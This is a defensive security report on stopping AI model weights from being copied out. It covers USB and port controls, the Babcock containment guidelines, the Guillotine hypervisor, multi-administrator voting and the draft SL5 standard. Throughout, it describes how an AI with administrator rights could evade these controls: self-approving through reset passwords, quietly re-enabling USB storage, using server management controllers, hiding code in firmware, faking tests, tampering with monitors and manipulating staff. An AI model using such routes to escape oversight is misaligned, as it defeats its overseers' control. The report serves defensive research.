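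The device-control program on SIPRNet was a reasonable defence against someone like Manning, who had an ordinary user's account, but it is much weaker against administrators, who install such programs, grant the exceptions and read the logs. In June 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander announced a two-person rule for administrators. In August he said the agency would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrators by automating their work. That leaves fewer people who can carry files out on a memory card, but it transfers their permissions to software. A company that has an AI agent administer its servers likewise gives the agent permissions like those Snowden had as an administrator.

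Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified material without using removable media. In 2022 he began typing it out in a chat group on Discord, and he later posted photographs of documents he had printed at work and taken home. His supervisors had noticed him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but several failed to report him as the rules required. The Air Force's inspector general found that nobody monitored print jobs and that night-shift staff could print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing.

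Printing is a practical way to steal documents, but a large model would take far too many pages. A page of text holds about 3 kilobytes, so the 4-bit copy would fill 175 million pages, though printing the data as dense patterns of dots might reduce this to about two million. Filming a screen is faster. If a program displayed 130,000 black or white squares and changed them ten times a second, a phone could record the 4-bit copy in about 37 days, assuming no errors. But somebody would have to leave the phone pointing at the screen all that time, in a room where phones are usually forbidden. Restrictions on drives and discs therefore protect weights better than they protected the military's documents, because the remaining routes are so slow. They give less protection to an encryption key or a password, which is short enough to copy onto a scrap of paper.

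### Two people at the drive

The US military developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Under the US government's glossary of security terms, both people must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step, so the second person has to understand the task. A guard who watches an engineer copy files but cannot tell a software log from part of a model does not satisfy the rule.

At a kiosk, one person brings a request that lists the files and explains why they have to leave. The other compares the list with what is about to go onto the disc, watches the copying and signs the log. For weights, the most useful thing to check is file size. An engineer who says that 500 gigabytes of files are test results should be questioned, even if the files are encrypted and nobody can read them. Dividing the 4-bit copy into 1,000 pieces of about half a gigabyte would make each transfer look ordinary,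 so someone also needs to add up the sizes in the log from time to time.

If a two-person rule requires only two approvals on a computer, it can fail even when the second person is alert and honest, because someone who has a colleague's password can give both approvals. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a civilian colleague entered his password at Snowden's terminal, and Snowden captured it and used it to reach more material. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

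An AI system with administrator rights could do this more easily, by creating a second account or resetting the password of an existing one and then approving its own request. Two physical locks on the kiosk, with the keys held by different people, would prevent this because the system would need both people to act, so persuading one of them would not be enough.

### Five ways to stop a computer writing

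Disabling write access with a setting takes little effort. NSA's *Disabling USB Storage Drives* (2008) gives instructions for several operating systems. On Linux, the administrator sets the system not to load the software that handles USB storage, then deletes that software so that nobody can load it by hand. Updating the kernel, the core of the operating system, restores the software, so the administrator has to delete it again after each update. Every step requires administrator rights, and anyone with those rights can reverse it.

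A setting in the BIOS, the program that starts the computer before the operating system loads, is somewhat harder to change. The administrator can switch off the ports there and set a password. But NSA's *Mitigation Monday 3* warns that the password can be bypassed or reset. Many manufacturers also supply tools that change BIOS settings from the running operating system, so a program that has the password may be able to turn the ports back on without anyone at the keyboard.

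A device-control agent is a program, unrelated to AI agents, that checks each device when someone connects it and allows or blocks it according to a central policy. NSA says this is probably the easiest approach to apply across a large organisation, though it takes time to manage. The program also leaves a record, and if someone with administrator rights on one machine shuts it down, the central server may detect that its reports have stopped. But someone who controls the server can allow devices on every machine at once and delete the record. The program also relies on devices to report their type correctly, and NSA notes that some USB sticks identify as CD drives.

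Police laboratories use hardware write blockers to examine a suspect's drive without altering it. The blocker is a small box between the computer and the drive that passes on read commands and blocks write commands. Changing the computer's software has no effect on the box, so a facility could use one to bring data in on a drive without letting the computer copy anything back. But someone in the room can unplug the box and connect the drive directly. The box also runs its own firmware, and if the computer can update that firmware, an intruder who controls the computer may be able to remove the block.

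On most write-once CDs, a laser records data by darkening spots in a layer of dye, and the dye cannot change back. Manning's rewritable disc instead had a metal alloy that a laser can switch repeatedly between two states. If the military had allowed only write-once discs, she could not have erased a music disc and reused it, although she could have brought in a blank one. A facility that wants discs to carry data only inwards should therefore also use drives that cannot write. The laser in a read-only drive is too weak to record a disc, and software cannot make it stronger. Write-once tape is less secure than its name suggests, because the drive's firmware normally enforces the restriction and the tape itself could be recorded over.

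NSA ranks removing drives and ports as the most effective way to prevent the use of removable media. It advises large organisations to do this when they buy computers, since altering thousands of existing ones may be impractical. Route Fifty's *Thumb drives are too often the victims of convenience* (2006) describes two cruder methods, disconnecting a port's wires inside the case and filling the port with glue. Technicians can reconnect the wires and sometimes clean out the glue, but they need tools and time at the machine. The Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory disabled or blocked ports on some of its computers after a security incident in 2006.

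| Measure | How someone reverses it | Could an AI system with administrator rights do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system setting | Change the setting or restore the deleted software | Yes |
| Device-control agent | Shut it down or change the central policy | Often, but the central server may record it |
| Hardware write blocker | Unplug the box or replace its firmware | Only if the computer can update the firmware |
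| Write-once disc in a read-only drive | Swap the drive for one that writes | No |
| Missing drive or port | Install one | No |

US government rules allow organisations to choose among these measures. Control MP-7 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to restrict or prohibit chosen types of media on chosen systems, and to ban portable storage devices that have no identifiable owner. A second control, as reproduced in *SC-41 Port and I/O Device Access*, lets the organisation disable or remove ports and drives physically or "logically" (in software), but describes the physical method as stronger. CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for US national security systems, likewise accepted physical changes, software settings, a device-control program or any combination of them as ways to disable write access.

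An organisation can therefore comply with these rules by using a setting to disable its ports, leaving the hardware intact. That may be adequate for ordinary office users, but it is a poor choice for a server on which an AI system might gain administrator rights.

### A disabled port and a missing one

Suppose a technician has left a 1 TB portable drive plugged into a server that holds model weights, and an administrator has disabled USB storage by deleting the software it needs from the operating system. An AI system that has gained administrator rights on the server could reinstall the software from an installation package, load it and write the 4-bit copy of the weights to the drive in about nine minutes. It could then disable USB storage again, so an inspector who checked only the settings would find nothing wrong. The technician could not have plugged in the drive if the server had been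 built without USB ports.

Removing a port is also easier to verify than disabling it. A disabled port looks the same as a working one, so an inspector has to test it by trying to write to a device, and the result holds only until someone changes the setting. An inspector can see that a port is missing, and can photograph the machine or seal its case to make later changes visible.

Removing the external ports may not be enough, because many circuit boards have spare USB connectors inside the case, where a technician could plug in a stick and close the lid. NSA warns that disabling the USB controllers in software may disrupt more than the external ports. Keyboards and mice often need USB, so a facility can keep the few machines that need them in locked cabinets and leave the servers without keyboards. NIST's advice on portable media for industrial equipment lists locked cabinets, port locks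 and epoxy among the physical options.

Most servers also contain a management controller, which office computers usually lack. This is a small separate computer that lets staff restart and repair the server remotely. Many of these controllers can make a file elsewhere on the network appear to the server as a USB drive. If the controller allows writing to that file, an AI system with administrator rights could use it as removable media, even on a server with no USB ports. To prevent this, the owner has to buy servers without the feature or leave the controller's network socket unconnected. Some controllers can share the server's main network cable, so the owner also has to check that the controller can't connect that way.

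## Two designs for sealing an AI inside its hardware

The US military restricted discs and memory sticks to stop people from carrying files out. Two research proposals assume instead that the AI system itself is trying to get out. The first, from 2017, is a set of guidelines for laboratories testing an AI they don't trust. The second, called Guillotine, is a 2025 design for a computer that runs an AI and its supervising program on separate processors. Both include disconnecting the machine from the outside world, and Guillotine also includes burning down the data centre.

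### A container for testing

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expanded their conference paper from the previous year on containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. They meant the container to be temporary, because an AGI that shared human values and let its makers correct it would not need one. But they doubted that developers would build one like that at the first attempt, so somebody would have to test unsafe versions.

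They based their threat model on "basic AI drives", the theory that an AI with almost any goal might also try to survive, improve itself and gain resources, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. From this they inferred that an unsafe AGI would probably fake its results during testing, tamper with the monitoring, seek more computing power, break into computers on the internet and leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices. They accepted that the theory might be wrong, in which case the real AGI would be less dangerous than the one they described.

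The escape route would depend on the AI's strengths. An AI skilled at hacking would look for software flaws, while one skilled at engineering might vary its computation so that the building's power use carried a message. A persuasive AI would try to get people to help it. Babcock and colleagues worried especially about people outside the project, because plugging in a cable looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is on the machine. A laboratory can screen and train the few people who deal with the AI directly, but they would face its cleverest attempts at manipulation.

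The guidelines also advised keeping books on cybersecurity and psychology away from the AI, since its developers control everything it learns from. This advice no longer fits current practice, because companies now train language models on much of the public internet, which includes manuals for the hardware the models run on and probably the guidelines themselves.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

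Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much developers would have to give up to use them.

- Light containment costs almost nothing in speed or convenience. It includes firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one). It suits teams that don't believe they have an AGI yet and want to avoid losing one before they notice.
- Medium containment adds costs that a responsible team could bear while competing with others. Examples are specialised hardware, outside supervisors who practise with drills, and stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
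- Heavy containment should hold even against an AI far more intelligent than people, and makes the AI much less useful. The laboratory might put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, or allow the AI only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffle them before anyone reads them.

Twenty yes-or-no answers contain 20 bits, too few for a persuasive argument. Sending out the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about 4.2 trillion answers. Few customers would pay for such a service. Babcock and colleagues expected that any laboratory that adopted heavy containment would fall behind in a race.

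Physical isolation, or air-gapping, is one of five kinds of mechanism in the guidelines. The other four are software: programming languages that prevent a program from introducing new code, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. Babcock and colleagues recommended combining different kinds because a single flaw is less likely to defeat them all. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years.

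Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) warned in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* that containment measures developed separately can leave gaps when combined. Their argument was theoretical, and they tested nothing. One could imagine, for example, that the removable-media team approves a USB keyboard because it stores no files, the network team ignores it because it has no network connection, and nobody checks its firmware.

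Babcock did not expect developers to use air gaps much. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, talk slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, he predicted that they would run all AGI experiments on networked computers so that they could get work done. He thought the likely compromise was to configure routers to limit which machines could exchange messages with the AI. That is close to how AI companies were running their tests in 2026.

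### What an air gap leaves open

Babcock and colleagues assumed that a laboratory could disconnect its machines from the internet, but argued that this air gap would not be enough because it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware.

Suppose a laboratory tests an AI on an isolated server for a month. If the AI can alter its test results, it may pass, and the laboratory will then connect it to the internet. If it can alter the monitoring software, the logs will show nothing unusual, whatever it did. If it can alter the server's firmware, some of its code may remain after staff wipe the drives and give the server to another project. In all three cases, the air gap works but the AI can get out later, because people act on false information or reuse a machine they believe is clean.

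The guidelines therefore pair isolation with tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. A technical tripwire checks for events such as the AI changing its own code. A semantic tripwire checks the AI's reasoning for signs that it plans to deceive its developers, which is harder because it requires understanding how the AI represents its plans. Both kinds must be kept where the AI can't read or change them. Babcock and colleagues had no hardware that guaranteed this, and Guillotine is largely an attempt to design such hardware.

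### Storage that is not a drive

A container should allow a "secure reset", the term in Babcock's slides for returning the machine to a known state with nothing left over from the previous AI. MIRI lists three existing tools that could defeat a reset, and each needs a different remedy.

| Tool | Where it stays | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | An accelerator's working memory | Turning off the power; restarting without a power cut does not |
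| BadUSB | The firmware of a USB device | Replacing the device or rewriting its firmware |
| IRATEMONK | The firmware of a hard disk's controller | Destroying the disk; wiping its files does not |

Researchers wrote Jellyfish and BadUSB as demonstrations. IRATEMONK appeared in a catalogue of NSA spying tools that leaked in 2013. The tool added code to programs as the computer read them from the disk, so reinstalling the operating system did not remove it.

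Many other parts of a server keep data when the power is off:

- The motherboard has a flash chip, typically 16 to 64 megabytes, for the program that starts the computer.
- The management controller has its own flash, from tens of megabytes to several gigabytes.
- Accelerators, network cards, storage controllers and many power supplies have small chips for their firmware.
- Some storage controllers have gigabytes of memory with a battery or flash backup, so that they don't lose data in a power cut.
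- Security chips hold a few kilobytes of keys, and each memory module has a tiny chip that describes it.
- Some network cards for large data centres are small computers, with up to 128 gigabytes of storage.
- Network switches and USB devices have firmware too, and many switches contain a full drive.

A large model no longer fits in ordinary firmware, though hiding a dormant copy of a whole AI there may have seemed plausible in 2017. The 4-bit copy would fill about 16,000 chips of 32 megabytes each, and the AI would have to erase the firmware that makes those devices work to make room. Five of the large network cards could hold the copy, so they are a more serious possibility. A small program is much easier to hide, because a few hundred kilobytes are enough for code that reopens a way into the network, along with a stolen password or an encryption key.

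Destroying only the drives removes most of the places where a full copy of the AI could be, but other parts of the server can still hold small programs and keys. Before the server leaves the building, the owner has to use the manufacturer's statement of volatility to find every part that keeps data, then destroy those parts or put the whole circuit board through a disintegrator, since a CD grinder won't work on them.

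Servers that stay in use are harder to secure. Altered firmware can report a successful update while leaving itself in place, so a careful technician rewrites the firmware chip directly with an external device. Many recent servers have a separate security chip that checks the firmware's digital signature at every start. This would catch most alterations if the security chip itself is intact.

### Separate processors for the AI and its supervisor

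*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, April 2025) proposed a new kind of hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. It is designed to contain a trained AI model, already in use, that studies its own sandbox to learn how to break it. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier presented the design as an answer to a common weakness in AI safety policies, the lack of technical means to enforce them.

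An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it controls. A core carries out instructions and keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A program can sometimes work out what the hypervisor has been doing by measuring how quickly these caches respond. According to The Stack, OpenAI's sandboxes used small virtual machines that relied on the processor's built-in virtualisation features. An agent that took over its virtual machine still had to break through the hypervisor to reach the host, but this kind of hypervisor normally shares cores with the virtual machines it separates.

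Guillotine runs the AI and the hypervisor on different cores, with separate memory and wiring. The hypervisor's cores can stop the AI's cores, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time or turn them off, but the AI's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor also locks the AI's memory so that the AI cannot add new program code, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself.

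The AI can't operate any device directly, even the accelerators that do its arithmetic. To send something over the network, it goes through the hypervisor:

1. The AI writes a request in a small area of memory that both sides can reach.
2. It sends a signal to a hypervisor core, which limits how many signals it accepts so that the AI can't overwhelm it.
3. The hypervisor reads the request and decides whether to allow it.
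4. If it does, the hypervisor operates the network card itself and puts any reply in the shared memory.

An AI with full administrator rights on its own cores still couldn't send any data by itself. As with a server that has a missing port, no setting under the AI's control can create the connection. Software makes the decision in step 3, though. Mickens and colleagues want a small hypervisor whose programmers prove mathematically that it has no errors such as memory leaks. Such a proof can show that the hypervisor follows its rules, but not that the rules will recognise a piece of a stolen model in an outgoing file.

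The design also guards against the AI persuading people to alter the hardware. The chips sit in cases that reveal tampering, and staff regularly check that nobody has changed or added equipment, which would also catch a hidden drive. When a Guillotine machine connects to another computer, it identifies itself as the host of a potentially dangerous AI. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that two AIs can't work together to improve each other. The AIs could still communicate through an ordinary rented server unless the hypervisors also blocked that server.

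### Six levels, from normal service to fire

Mickens and colleagues defined six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The AI works normally, through the hypervisor | – |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Change the restrictions |
| Severed | The AI loses all access to devices but stays powered | Restore access |
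| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect and restart |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the equipment damages the cables | Fit new cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the site | Rebuild |

Severed is the best level for investigators because the AI can no longer send anything but its working memory is intact. They can examine what it was doing or feed it simulated replies to see how it reacts. Going offline is safer if the AI may have compromised the hypervisor, but cutting the power erases the evidence in working memory. Decapitation is slower to undo. An administrator whom the AI has persuaded can reverse a switch in seconds, but fitting new cables takes time and involves other people, who may ask why.

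Immolation, whether by flood, electromagnetic pulse or fire, is a poor way to erase model weights. NSA does not accept flooding as a way to sanitize any storage medium, and data-recovery companies regularly recover files from flooded drives. An electromagnetic pulse may destroy a drive's electronics, but the platters can keep their magnetisation unless the field is as strong as a degausser's. Fire erases drives if they reach the temperatures NSA requires. Parts of a burning building get hotter than that, but drives inside a metal rack may not, and firefighters would be trying to cool them. Somebody would still have to search the ruins for drives and shred them.

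Going offline would bring most of the benefit of fire, if the company encrypted its drives and stored the keys elsewhere. Cutting the power stops the running model, and erasing the keys makes the stored copies unreadable. If it was a false alarm, the site can reopen the next day, as long as another site has a backup of the weights. Unlike erasing the keys, fire can destroy altered firmware and hidden storage, and it works even if the AI has leaked the keys. But it would endanger staff and neighbours, so administrators would probably hesitate until it was too late.

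Destroying one site also leaves copies at other sites untouched. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) says that companies spread their AI systems across many data centres with backups, so the systems cannot be switched off at a single point. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that cutting off one building could be "trivially easy". Doing so on a global scale might mean shutting down the internet, according to the newspaper's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

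### Seven administrators and a heartbeat

In Mickens and colleagues' Guillotine design, seven administrators control the machine from a separate console, connected by wires that the AI's cores can't reach. Five of the seven must agree to move the machine to a less restrictive level, but only three to move it to a more restrictive one. The hypervisor can tighten the restrictions by itself but never loosen them. A tamper-resistant security device counts the votes, so the AI couldn't forge approvals just by resetting passwords.

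The purpose is to withstand an AI that manipulates some of the administrators. Suppose the AI had a one-in-ten chance of persuading each one, and each decided independently. Its chance of persuading at least five of seven would be about 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 100 for persuading both people under a two-person rule. Real administrators would not decide independently, because they work for the same company and read the same reports. One convincing false report could sway them all.

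The low threshold for tightening restrictions is also risky. Under the same assumptions, the chance of persuading at least three administrators is about 1 in 39, and the design does not set a higher threshold for immolation than for probation. Three misled or malicious administrators could therefore destroy the site. An AI that had already copied itself out might benefit, because the fire would destroy the logs of its escape. A sensible rule would let three people disconnect the machine but require five or more to destroy it.

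The console and the hypervisor also exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If either stops receiving it, the machine goes offline. An AI that crashed the hypervisor or blocked its line to the console would therefore shut itself down. This is a good answer to critics of proposed AI "kill switches" who ask what would stop an AI from disabling the switch, but it helps less if the AI takes over the hypervisor and keeps sending the signal.

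Mickens and colleagues do not specify the interval between heartbeats. At 10 gigabits per second, 75 gigabytes, or a seventh of the 4-bit copy, can leave in a minute, so an interval of a few seconds would be much safer than one of several minutes. But a shorter interval makes a brief fault more likely to interrupt service.

### The chips do not exist

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a 2025 operating systems workshop for early-stage ideas. They describe no prototype and give no speed measurements. *Governed MCP* (2026), which proposes a different way to control AI agents, wrongly describes Guillotine as running on ordinary processors, with custom chips as a later step. The original design calls for new processors because no ordinary one has the separate wiring. A normal hypervisor on today's chips would provide some isolation, but it would lack the private memory and control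 lines that Guillotine depends on.

The most detailed criticism comes from Edera, which sells isolation software that competes with this design. Its *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* praises the hypervisor's simplicity but objects that sending all communication with devices through it could slow the AI badly. This is a serious problem for large models, because the H200 accelerators in one server can each exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with the others. The hypervisor would need enormous capacity to inspect all this traffic, but if the accelerators communicate directly, it can't monitor part of the AI's computation. Mickens and colleagues designed the processor cores in detail but did not work out how to supervise a model spread over many accelerators.

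Some later work has the same aim but uses existing chips. *Airlock* (2026) puts the supervisor in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the computer. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and took over the host would still have trouble reading or changing the supervisor. *Airlock* depends on the processor's protections having no exploitable flaw, whereas Guillotine would avoid many such flaws by keeping the supervisor on separate hardware from the AI. Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes it as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that leave their boundaries.

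A secure weight module is a proposed device that would store the weights and do all the model's computation inside one tamper-resistant unit. It would accept only a few commands and run no general-purpose software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists it among the hardware that researchers still need to develop. If the module had no command for reading out the weights, it would be a stronger barrier to self-exfiltration than Guillotine, because Guillotine's supervisor might wrongly approve a request for them.

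### Noticing before the copy leaves

Cutting a cable prevents an escape only if it happens before the whole copy has gone through. The 4-bit copy takes seven minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and 42 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Three administrators could hardly read an alarm, discuss it and vote in that time, especially at night. Burning the building afterwards would destroy the company's copy but leave the escaped one running.

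Only an automatic response is fast enough, and Guillotine's depends on a detector that Mickens and colleagues treat as a "black box". They suggest existing methods, such as filtering the AI's inputs and outputs or interrupting its computation when it enters a suspicious state. The hypervisor protects these methods and gives them access to everything on the AI's cores, which is an improvement on monitors that the AI could tamper with. But they still have to recognise misbehaviour, and a detector that works on one model may not work on another.

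*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from the theory of computation that no program can decide for every possible program whether it will cause harm, so no detector can be perfect. The proof matters less in practice than the title suggests, because a detector can block anything it cannot classify, although this also blocks harmless work, and cutting a cable does not require deciding whether a program is harmful.

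False alarms are a more immediate problem. If an AI makes a million requests a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be 100 false alarms a day. No company would disconnect its data centre that often. Companies would probably set most alarms to trigger probation instead, which adds extra logging but leaves the network link open while somebody investigates.

An agent can also do harm through the channels it is allowed to use. Edera gives the example of an agent that can publish code or manage other servers. If the agent hid instructions in code that people later ran elsewhere, the hypervisor would process an ordinary, permitted request. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between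 agents and the machines running their models.

The large size of the weights makes an attempt to copy them out easier to detect. Even a detector that can't judge an AI's intentions can measure how much data it sends, and few legitimate requests involve sending out half a terabyte. If the hardware also capped the rate of outgoing data, sending the copy would take days or longer, which would give the seven administrators time to vote.

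## The draft SL5 standard: isolated enclaves and a hardware limit on outgoing data

The most detailed plan for using hardware to cap outgoing data is a draft security standard for AI companies, published in March 2026. It is called SL5, after the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. The draft combines the cap with isolated networks, guarded rooms and new requirements for accelerators. It makes one large exception to the cap, for drives that people carry between sites.

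### RAND's five levels

RAND defined each level by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, which staff reach only through restricted interfaces |
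| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also wanted attackers to face two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts it interviewed mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the top two, and some thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

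### The plan and its purpose

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. A company that prepared in time should be able to switch to it within six months. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out version 0.1 of the group's standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assumed an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, working for years with up to $1 billion. This version concentrates on things a company has to start early, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

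The draft standard is mainly intended for a company whose AI systems are close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, the company earns more by using a model for internal research than by using it to serve customers. Their plan depends on this argument, because a company could not sell online access to a model on the isolated network they describe.

### A network inside a network

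The draft describes two areas, one inside the other. The larger one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centres and offices in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one should not expose it. Thiergart and colleagues call this network air-gapped, although its traffic between cities runs through cables outside the guarded buildings.

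It contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the model's weights to train it, run it, fine-tune it or examine its inner workings. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network cable may directly join two enclaves. Researchers outside an enclave can send the model questions and receive answers, but they can't read its weights.

Experiments designed by the model run outside the enclave, in a restricted environment on the wider network. An agent that broke out of that environment would still have to enter the enclave to reach the weights, get them out, and then move them across the air gap.

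The weak point is the area between the two boundaries. If an AI system slowly moved its weights out of the enclave, it could assemble a copy on the wider network, where code can run without full human review. The copy would still be on the company's machines but free of the enclave's restrictions, and it could wait there for a connection to the outside.

Isolated networks sometimes get connected by accident. RAND notes that many classified networks automatically test for contact with the internet, and one expert told it that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. Attackers can also cause a connection by disrupting an important service so that staff rushing to fix it plug outside equipment into the isolated network, according to RAND. An AI system that operated part of the service could do the same, so RAND's SL5 forbids connecting outside equipment even when the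 repair is urgent.

### Signed code only

Software may run in a Weight Enclave only after the company has tested and signed it. The company uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact code, and the machine checks the signature before running the code. Changing a single character of the code makes the signature invalid. An AI system that got into the enclave therefore could not simply write and run a program to copy itself out.

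Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclave, which would be a heavy burden for researchers who study a model's inner workings. These researchers usually write a few lines, look at the result and try something else. Under the draft, each attempt would have to go through testing and signing first. RAND had already found that popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights.

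A signature proves only that someone with the key approved the code, not that the code is safe. If one AI system writes the code and another reviews it, the company may sign a program that contains a hidden way for an AI system to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues warn about inputs designed to deceive AI code reviewers, and they expect models to do important security work.

Signed programs can also leak data in combination. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers into a temporary area, and another sends that area's contents out as the result of a calculation. Each is harmless in its usual place, but someone who controlled the order could run them in succession to send out weights. The draft suggests either firmware that allows only approved sequences or larger programs that combine many operations and that engineers check as a whole. It leaves open whether either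 is practical for training and running large models.

### Accelerators that shut out the server

An accelerator sits inside a server whose main processor, the host, sends it data and programs. On an ordinary server, a person or AI system with administrator rights on the host can usually read the weights from the host's memory or request them from the accelerator.

The draft would give the accelerator control of its own memory. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access before decrypting them. It encrypts anything confidential again before restoring that access. The keys are in a separate part of the chip that the host can't read, and an administrator on the host can't override any of this. An AI system that took over the host would find only encrypted data, a protection that ordinary drive encryption doesn't give on a running server.

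The accelerators must also encrypt the data they send each other, run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and resist physical tampering. Today's chips don't meet all these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a protected part of the host's processor, and manufacturers don't claim that their protections withstand physical attacks. Chip makers have to include these features in a chip's design years before it goes on sale. A company that wanted to switch to SL5 within six months would need to have the right accelerators installed already.

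### Doors, escorts and two people

The rooms follow the rules for US intelligence facilities, with some changes. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure shielded against radio signals, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Everyone enters and leaves through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first. No one may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Equipment in the room must be connected by cable, and staff must remove or disable any wireless parts.

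The draft sorts staff into five levels of trust. Only people at the highest level may enter without an escort. They escort everyone else, including repair technicians, and log what the others do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and operations on the weights also need two approvals. The draft suggests enforcing the approval rule with cryptography, for example by giving each person part of a key.

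Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough. A private employer cannot search government records the way an intelligence agency can. The draft lists government involvement as an open question.

Guards also need time to arrive, and the intelligence rules allow them five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is in the open. In that time, a thief with a 1,000 MB/s drive could copy 300 gigabytes, and one with a 4,000 MB/s drive could copy 1.2 terabytes, more than twice the size of the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. The guards would probably still catch a person in the room, but the company has to rely on encryption and on servers without usable ports to stop the copying.

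### The limit on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the enclave's boundary to limit how fast data can leave. They intend this limit to prevent the theft of weights even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt. They don't specify a device, but one simple possibility is a transmitter whose electronics can't send data faster than the limit. If the limit were instead a software setting on a router, an AI system with administrator rights could raise it.

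The time needed to send out a copy is its size divided by the rate. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The first rate, 10 gigabits per second, is ordinary for a data-centre link. The second, 1 megabit per second, is slow even for a home connection. An AI system could shorten both times by compressing the weights first. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4, for example, would shrink the terabyte to 250 gigabytes.

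| Outgoing rate | 1 TB of weights | The same weights, compressed fourfold | Ordinary text per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 230 million words |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 6 hours | 2.3 million words |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 23,000 words |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 6 years | 230 words |

The idea is attractive because a limited link can still carry a lot of text, as the last column shows. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, so a 1 Mbit/s link could carry the output of about 300 copies writing at once. That is probably enough for a research team reading the answers.

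The hardware limit may allow too little outgoing data for the automated research that the draft is meant to protect. If 30,000 copies of the model wrote at that speed and all their text had to leave the enclave, the link would need nearly 100 Mbit/s. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in less than a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only final answers without the model's reasoning, combining results before they leave, or having the protected model write a plan for less capable models outside to carry out. The company could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but then more software would run next to the weights.

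A tight limit on outgoing data can slow incoming data too, because ordinary internet protocols send back an acknowledgement for every packet or two that arrives. Data diodes, which carry data in only one direction, avoid this problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that uses them.

### How slow is slow enough

The figure of 93 days assumes that a thief needs the whole terabyte. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit copy, and warns that even a quarter of a model made of many experts might work well enough to be dangerous. A quarter of the compressed copy is 62.5 gigabytes, which would take less than six days to send at 1 Mbit/s. To be safe, RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

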